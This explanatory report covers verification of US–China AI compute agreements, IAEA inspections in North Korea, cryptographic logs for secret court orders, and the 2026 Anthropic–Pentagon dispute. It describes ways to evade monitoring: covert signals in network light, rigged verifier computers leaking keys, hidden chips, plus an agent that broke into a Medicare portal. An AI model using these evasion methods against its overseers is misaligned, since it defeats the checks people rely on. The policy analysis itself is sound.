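Suppose the US and China agree that their large data centres will run only AI models that have passed certain tests, and the US wants to check a site in China. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the US could do this. China would check American sites in the same way.

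The chips sit in groups of a few hundred, and each group can communicate with the outside only through cables that inspectors have examined. An American network tap on each cable copies the passing data, turns it into hashes, and sends the Americans only the hashes, which commit China to the data without revealing it. A splitter gives the Chinese engineers the same signal, so they can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The engineers also pass the signal through their own equipment, in case the timing or colour of the light carries a hidden message. A second splitter lets the Americans confirm that the hashes came through unchanged.

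China keeps the data, with a declaration of what the chips were doing. The Americans later pick some of the hashes at random, and China has to put the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre. The room contains three computers, one trusted by each government and one by a third party. Suppose China declares that an approved model, M, answered request x with reply y. In simplified form, each computer checks that

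H(x, y) = h and M(x) = y,

where h is the hash from the tap. If China has altered the data, the first check fails. If it used a different model, the second should fail. When all three computers agree that nothing is wrong, the Americans learn only that the sample passed.

Cankaya uses three computers because neither government could safely trust a complicated chip the other had made or tampered with. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple devices. In Cankaya's design, the only parts that both governments must trust are ones that cannot compute, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres.

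Harack and colleagues would instead rerun the samples in a neutral data centre that the countries build and guard together. China would then have to send some of its most sensitive data abroad, albeit in encrypted form. Cankaya's plan keeps the data at home but needs a sealed room in every large data centre, and each room is another place where secrets could leak.

An article in Lawfare argues that secure enclaves in existing chips are probably good enough to start with, and that the method OpenMined tested with Anthropic and the British government could be used at scale today. Starting this way would give companies and regulators useful experience, but China would have little reason to trust American chip makers' keys.

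### What researchers think is feasible

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also from July 2025, combines six kinds of evidence so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. The evidence comes from security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) brings together Chinese and Western researchers, who discuss checks based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure.

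| Proposal | What it considers feasible | When | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Checking rules about computation in data centres | Within a few years, with serious effort | Most questions of enforcement |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Six largely independent checks on projects that use thousands of chips for months | Checks that rely on people could start soonest; the technical ones need substantial research | Which technical rules would actually make AI safer |
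| Cankaya | Identifying every computation with devices added to existing data centres | The aim is to install them in weeks or months | What happens after a failed check |
| Shih and colleagues | Three complementary approaches | Depends on the method | Which arrangements both countries would accept |

Cankaya's timetable is the most attractive because AI is improving so quickly, but it assumes that the parts already exist. No one has yet built one of the main parts, a hard-wired filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic. The paper is also an openly unfinished draft, and it includes a request for experts to find its mistakes.

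Harack and colleagues note that their method can't by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, because a model could use those tools to bring in or send out data. This gap has become more important since they wrote, because many AI systems now work as agents. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal caused harm through this kind of connection.

### A hundred missing chips

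An inspector also has to establish that a country hasn't left anything out of its declaration. If a data centre has N chips, each performing s operations a second, and the operator hides a share u of them, the hidden chips reach a limit of L operations after

t = L / (u × N × s)

seconds. In the example from the start of the report (N = 10,000, s = 10^15, u = 1 per cent and L = 10^24), t is 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. To stop anyone reaching the limit within a year, inspectors would have to make sure that no more than about 32 chips were missing.

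The limit stays at 32 chips however many the country owns. That is 0.32 per cent of 10,000 chips, but only 0.0032 per cent of a million. As with ballots, the number of random checks needed to catch a given percentage of false reports doesn't grow with the total, but inspectors have to rule out a smaller percentage in a country with more chips. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching 32 misused chips, they would need about 950 random checks among 10,000 chips and about 95,000 among a million.

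Computers could manage that. Cankaya expects them to screen millions of computations a day. Even zero-knowledge proofs might be fast enough for some models. The paper cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips could produce 95,000 proofs in about nine days. The leading models are much larger and would take longer.

But no check on declared chips can reveal an undeclared site. A warehouse with 100 hidden chips would use less electricity than a large supermarket, so it wouldn't stand out in satellite images either. By the estimate mentioned earlier, smugglers moved more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. At full speed, that many chips could together perform 10^24 operations in about 37 minutes.

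*Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies partly on spies and whistleblowers to find hidden sites. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it. A project with 200 staff would then have an 87 per cent chance of exposure within a year, while one with five staff would have a 5 per cent chance. Real whistleblowers would also have to weigh the risk of prison, particularly if their own government ran the project.

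Small violations are therefore the hardest to catch, and the paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for 60 days would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the example. A treaty with a limit of 10^26 would be much easier to check, because a cheat would need to hide about 3,200 chips for a year. But Harack and colleagues assume that developers may soon need far less computation to build equally capable models. If they are right, governments will have to lower the limit to keep it useful, which will make violations easier to hide.

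### Cheating or a fault

When a check fails, the inspectors may not know why. A cable could be faulty, a stray particle could have changed a bit in memory, or the software could have misjudged an unusual case. If computers made 2 million checks a day and one in a million failed by accident, there would be about two false alarms a day. If the two governments treated every alarm as a violation, the treaty would soon collapse, but if they ignored the alarms, a cheat could pass off a real violation as a fault.

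A dishonest government could also make its own computer in the sealed room disagree with the other two whenever a check was about to expose it. The computers release a result only if all three agree, so the other government would learn only that they had disagreed. The checking government could cheat too, by deliberately making its computer give wrong answers that each signal one bit of secret information. Two such "faults" a day would be enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in about four months.

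Cankaya therefore wants the governments to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate, and on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations to determine whether the cause was an error or a deliberate violation. Cankaya warns against overconfidence, citing the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, but doesn't design the investigations, because they are partly a political question. Yet much of the value of the hashes and sealed rooms depends on those investigations, because a failed check may never become convincing evidence if investigators can't enter a suspicious building or question its staff.

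### What inspectors found in North Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has the most experience with this problem. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons. In May 1992 it declared to the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, in a single operation in 1990.

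Inspectors took samples from the laboratory and worked out when somebody had purified the plutonium. One form of plutonium slowly turns into another element, americium, and half of it has changed after about 14.3 years. After t years, the share that has changed is

1 − 2^(−t/14.3),

which is about 5 per cent after one year and 14 per cent after three. If North Korea had purified its plutonium only once, all the samples would have given the same date. Instead they pointed to operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The declaration was false, but the samples couldn't show whether the missing plutonium amounted to a few grams or enough for a bomb.

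American satellite images suggested that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste at two other sites. Examining that waste might have settled the question, and the IAEA demanded access to the sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the United Nations Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

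The United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear site before the two countries reached a deal in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium, another route to a bomb, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its final withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

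North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions five days later, more than 13 years after the IAEA had reported the breach. North Korea has since tested five more bombs.

The inspectors discovered the false declaration in less than a year, and their work helped bring about the deal that stopped the plutonium plant for eight years. But North Korea's leaders wanted the bomb more than foreign trade, of which they had little. They could also shell Seoul if attacked, and China was reluctant to support sanctions.

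### When proof changes behaviour

Cankaya's rule is that to deter cheating, the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, must be greater than the gain. The same rule applied to Gujarat's pollution auditors. Suppose a secret AI project is worth $200 billion to a government and inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The penalty must then exceed about $211 billion. If the other government would only complain, even certain detection wouldn't be enough. Better verification raises the chance of detection but not the penalty, which depends on what other countries are willing to do.

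The Security Council could do little, because the United States and China can both veto its sanctions. Each could still restrict trade with the other and ask its allies to do the same. The evidence would have to be strong, because allies that remember the faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons won't accept serious economic losses on an intelligence agency's word. A government caught cheating would also find it harder to get other countries to sign agreements with it. Leaders who are already isolated, or who expect AI to make allies unnecessary, have less reason to care about these consequences.

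The most credible penalty may be for the other country to stop complying too. This threat was useless against North Korea, because the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons and gained nothing by threatening to build more. It could work between two countries that both prefer mutual restraint to a race. Harack and colleagues compare their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any single round but both lose if cheating becomes normal. Players can sustain cooperation if they discover cheating quickly and expect to keep dealing with each other.

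The Cold War provides an encouraging example. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defence didn't allow it. The Soviet Union insisted the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviets took it down. In 1989 the Soviets admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. They wanted the next treaty and better relations more than they wanted an unfinished radar.

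In other cases, the threat to withdraw fails to stop the violation, and the agreement ends. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and Russia kept the missile.

An AI agreement would leave much less time to respond than the Soviet radar did. In the example of the 100 hidden chips, a three-month investigation that began halfway through the training run would end after the run did. The cheating country could then copy the weights onto a few small drives, and inspectors could not confirm that it had destroyed every copy. If the model also gave that country a decisive military advantage, the other country might no longer be able to punish it. The threat of withdrawal is therefore most useful if inspectors can catch a violation early, while the cheating country would still be harmed by the agreement ending.

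### Who would punish a violation

The AI proposals cover punishment in much less detail than detection. Harack and colleagues write that an agreement needs both, but they concentrate on verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a country's refusal to cooperate could itself count as a violation. Such a rule would have avoided some of the argument over North Korea's waste sites, because inspectors wouldn't have needed to prove what was in them. But a country would then be in danger if it refused an unreasonable demand, so an independent body would have to judge which demands were fair.

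Harack and colleagues also describe equipment that would let each country punish the other directly. Everything leaving a data centre would be encrypted with keys from both governments, and neither could read it alone. If the US suspected cheating at a Chinese site, it could withhold its key, and China couldn't use a newly trained model anywhere else. This would work much faster than sanctions, but it would also let either government block the other's legitimate work during an unrelated quarrel. Chips that need permission to run have the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends caution about equipment that both verifies and enforces, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any punishment.

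If the United States and China were the only two parties, any joint punishment would need both countries' approval, and the one accused of cheating would never give it. A larger group could outvote the accused, but both countries would probably demand a veto like the one each has in the UN Security Council. Punishment is therefore likely to be limited to what each country can do by itself, such as restricting trade or leaving the agreement.

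### Rules for everyone else

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement centred on a coalition led by the United States and China. It would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research while letting people keep using current, safe AI applications. They concede that it creates some risk of authoritarian rule.

Other countries would have good reason to worry about rules these two governments wrote. If AI models needed approval before use, the United States and China could decide which tests a Brazilian or Indian company had to pass. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set a precedent by recognising five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and barring its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Those five at least promised to negotiate disarmament. Countries outside an AI agreement might not even see the evidence that the United States and China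 were obeying their own limits.

Citizens would be in a worse position. Cankaya's security plan treats each government and all its companies as a single party that may cheat. This makes sense for catching a hostile state, but it means the system protects people's conversations from the foreign government and not from their own. The data centre also has to keep the original data, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as the other country may ask for a sample. A chatbot that deletes every conversation, as Meta's Incognito Chat does, would be hard to accommodate, so the treaty would give governments a reason to forbid that kind of deletion.

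The two governments might also agree on a rule that harms their citizens. Cankaya's examples of banned uses include covert influence campaigns run with AI. Both governments could interpret this ban to cover an anonymous group of dissidents who use a chatbot to write leaflets. Inspectors would confirm that each country was blocking these requests and find no violation. Although rivals have a strong incentive to expose each other's cheating, they have no incentive to expose an abuse they both want.

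Harack and colleagues reply that their system avoids centralising power, because each country keeps control of its own hardware and data. No world authority would run the data centres, and there could be several neutral sites in different countries. If mutual checking worked, it would also stop either government from secretly building an AI system powerful enough to dominate the other or the rest of the world. For a small country, such dominance may be the most dangerous concentration of power, and the agreement would make it less likely even if that country never saw any of the evidence.

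This is a good argument for an agreement, but the two governments don't have to write the rules alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that trusted and confidential checks could help share AI's benefits as well as prevent an arms race. IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to develop their own technical capacity for verification. Some of them could supply the third computer in the sealed rooms, which would make it harder for the two powers to agree to hide a failed check. They could also publish how many checks had failed and how many of those failures remained unexplained, without revealing secrets. But the third computer would run the same program as the other two, so a country that supplied it would also need a say in what the program looked for.

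## Proving that a government keeps to its own limits

An AI treaty wouldn't protect people from their own government, but citizens could use the same verification tools to check that government. The government would become the prover and have to show that it obeys its own rules. This would directly reduce the concentration of power, because the public would be checking the party that holds the secrets.

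### Secret orders on a public log

American police often use a judge's order to get someone's emails or other records from a technology company. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google alone received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal their orders and forbid the company to tell its customer, because a suspect who knew about the search could destroy evidence.

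Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled such requests, has described the problems this secrecy causes. Judges forget to unseal old orders, so temporary secrets become permanent. The customer can't appeal an order she doesn't know about, and the company usually finds it cheaper to comply. The judges who sign the orders therefore have "literally no appellate guidance", and neither Congress nor the public can tell how much surveillance takes place. Smith proposed attaching a public cover sheet to every order, listing basic facts such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal.

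Frankle and colleagues designed a cryptographic version in which everyone involved posts entries to a public log that nobody can edit.

| Who posts | What they post | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | A commitment to the order, and the date its seal expires | An order exists, and when to ask for it |
| The police | A commitment to their request, and a proof that it matches an order | A judge approved the request |
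| The company | A commitment to the data it supplied, and a proof that the order covers it | The company supplied only what the judge allowed |
| The courts together | Totals | How many orders there were, and for what kinds of crime |

The police's proof is the central step. Frankle and colleagues built it with a hash function and a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof, but an older kind of commitment, which they also mention, is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a judge lets the police search email account number 7. As in the earlier examples, all the calculations keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The judge picks a random number, 4, and posts

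2⁷ × 3⁴ = 18.

The police ask the company for account 7, pick their own random number, 9, and post

2⁷ × 3⁹ = 4.

Nobody can tell from 18 and 4 which account either entry refers to. The judge's sealed order tells the police the judge's random number, so they can work out that multiplying their entry by 3⁶ turns it into the judge's. They publish the 6, and anyone can check that 4 × 3⁶ leaves 18. This works because both entries contain the same 2⁷. If the police had asked for account 8, they couldn't have found a number that connected the entries. (With numbers this small they could find one by trial and error, but not with the much longer numbers of a real system.)

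Linking a request to a particular order might reveal which judge signed it and when. The police can instead prove that the request matches one of the last 1,000 orders, without saying which.

The system needs little storage or computing time. Each proof takes up 287 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. The police's computer needs between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make one. Checking it takes a few milliseconds, or about a third of a second if the request could match any of 1,000 orders. For the totals, each judge splits her figures into 12 random-looking shares and sends one to each of 12 federal appeals courts, much as the three colleagues split their salaries. In a test with invented data, the appeals courts' part of the system added up figures from 1,000 judges, roughly the whole federal judiciary, in less than 20 seconds. More complicated questions, such as how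 many judges had issued more than ten orders to Google, took tens of minutes in the larger tests, which is fast enough for a report that comes out once or twice a year.

### What the log can miss

In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this system, the company would have checked the log for a matching entry before handing anything over, so the prosecutor would have had to fake that entry too.

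The log is much weaker if the police and the company cooperate. They could post nothing, and Frankle and colleagues concede that technology alone can't make a log match what happened. Their design relies on judges to ask for the entries when prosecutors bring the data to court as evidence. But intelligence agencies may never bring their data to court. The special court that oversees national security surveillance meets in secret, and it has complained that it has no independent way to check whether agencies obey its orders.

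The system also assumes that judges post their orders honestly, and it doesn't check whether they should have signed them. A judge who approved every request would still produce a flawless log, so the expiry date may be the most valuable entry. Once it passes, a journalist or defence lawyer can ask for the order, and if the judge releases it, the person it targeted can challenge it. This step uses very little cryptography and depends on the court answering the request.

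In *MIT CSAIL's cryptographic system encourages transparency w/public log of data requests* (2018), Smith called the system a "proof of concept" and hoped that court administrators would embrace the idea. No court appears to have adopted it since.

### Rules that nobody may read

Governments increasingly use software to choose whose taxes to audit or whom to search at an airport, and they often keep the rules secret so that people can't dodge them. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the source code is neither necessary nor enough to hold such systems accountable. They aim for "procedural regularity", which means that the government fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone.

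Suppose a tax office scores returns with a secret formula, f. Before any returns arrive, it publishes a commitment to f. When it audits someone, it gives her a zero-knowledge proof that the committed formula, applied to her return x, produced her score:

y = f(x).

The proof doesn't reveal the formula to the person being scored, but it shows her that the office didn't rewrite it after she criticised the president. It wouldn't help her if the formula had always added points for donating to opposition charities. The office could also prove that the formula ignores donations, but the formula might still pick out the same people by postcode or profession.

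The difficulty is greater when the secret rule is the law itself. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, by Goldwasser and Park, opens with a Franz Kafka parable about people who are convinced that their rulers apply the secret laws scrupulously but still find it painful to live under them. According to Frankle and colleagues, Goldwasser and Park would use zero-knowledge proofs to show that officials' recorded actions are consistent with a secret court's decisions. Goldwasser and Park point out that the scheme could run on the Ethereum blockchain, so the government wouldn't have to keep the log.

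Kafka's subjects would then have proof of what they had only believed. If officials ever published a ruling, anyone could check that nobody had altered it. Until then, the subjects wouldn't know the law. A woman wondering whether the government may record her calls to a brother abroad would learn only that the government was following some rule.

### When the state uses AI

Barez and colleagues write that governments almost never enable technical safeguards, such as privacy protection, by default in their AI systems. They want researchers to develop public logs that attach a zero-knowledge proof to each of a system's decisions, so that journalists and campaign groups could check whether the government had followed its rules. They list building such logs as an unsolved problem because the available tools are brittle.

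Cost may not be the main obstacle for small models. In Scaramuzza and colleagues' tests, proving one result from an image classifier took 7.8 seconds. If a city's cameras used a similar model to make a million checks a day, about 90 workstations running constantly could prove them all, and a government that had paid for the cameras could probably afford that.

For large models, secure enclaves are more practical than proofs, and outsiders could use them to check on a government, as Gloria Z suggests. Suppose a police force says that it uses face recognition only to find people named in warrants. The program in its enclave could reject any face submitted without a judge's signature, and campaign groups could request a signed report from the chip confirming that this program was running. Refusing to provide the report would be suspicious, as it would be for a company, though a government can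 often say that even the report would endanger national security.

The police could still run a second copy of the software without the warrant check, just as a company could run an unfiltered chatbot. Inspectors can search a company's data centre for hidden machines if the law lets them. To search a police or military data centre, they would need the backing of somebody the police or the army obeys.

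### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, a supplier to the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), tried to hold the government to a limit on AI surveillance. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out much of the history of the dispute.

The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's AI model for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

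Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that it wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. Anthropic offered to help the department switch suppliers if it disagreed.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would ever have a veto over the department. He wrote publicly that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had "no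 interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement.

An under secretary, Emil Michael, gave more specific reasons. He feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. He said its leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to the two limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection to that use.

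Hegseth has a valid point about unelected executives, and so did the British government when it complained about Apple. But voters can hold the government to a limit on surveillance only if they can find out when it breaks that limit.

### Who could check the limits

Nobody outside the government could check whether it kept to its limits. The California court found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, see the department's questions to Claude or directly observe how the department used the model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each question, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the software that produced them couldn't block anything. As Anthropic's deal with the department collapsed, OpenAI announced its own, which reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called it "safety theater" in a memo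 to staff.

The risk scores could have been the start of a better check. An enclave could count the questions that scored high for domestic surveillance and send a signed monthly total to a judge, an inspector general and a committee of Congress, without showing them the questions. Anthropic could not use this check to interrupt an operation, which would address Michael's main fear.

But the two sides disagreed about the limit, so they couldn't have agreed on what to count. Suppose an agency legally buys the location records of a million phones and asks Claude to list everyone who attended a protest. This is probably a serious violation of Anthropic's rule, but it doesn't violate a rule allowing "all lawful uses" if courts consider it lawful. Counting it as one violation would also understate its seriousness, because a single question can cover a million people. "Lawful" is a particularly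 poor specification for a machine to check, since judges may take years to decide what it covers.

### The ban and the two rulings

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use a 1950s law on defence production to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.

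The California court set aside one designation on 27 August. It ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its views, and found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access or shut down models it has already delivered. The court accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the second law is broader. The majority held that it covers a supplier who can limit what a product does, even with "noble intentions". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the judges thought the department couldn't be expected to keep using old versions. They also found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen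 Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation remains in force.

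### Who can make a government take part

A company can refuse to sell, but that limits the government only if the other suppliers refuse too. Suppose five companies could do the work and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of insisting on a limit. The chance that all five insist is 33 per cent, so the government will probably find one that doesn't. The threat of being blacklisted makes each company less likely to insist.

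A legislature could apply the same limit to every supplier and to any AI the government builds itself, and could withhold money from agencies that fail to provide proofs. But legislators often exempt the agencies that most need watching. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts national security. A majority that supports the government may also be reluctant to embarrass it.

Judges have more direct control over the police, because police requests need a judge's signature. Judges could refuse new requests from a force that hadn't logged its previous ones, and exclude evidence that had no log entries. They are more reluctant to interfere with the armed forces. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes how the Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed financial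 harm to "a single private company" against the danger of a court managing how the military obtains AI during a war. They might be just as reluctant to make the military prove how it uses AI.

No government appears to have adopted cryptographic proofs that its surveillance or its use of AI stays within legal limits. The courts that approve police searches are the most likely place to start. Judges could post cryptographic commitments to their own orders, along with the dates when the seals on those orders expire, before the police or companies agree to post anything.
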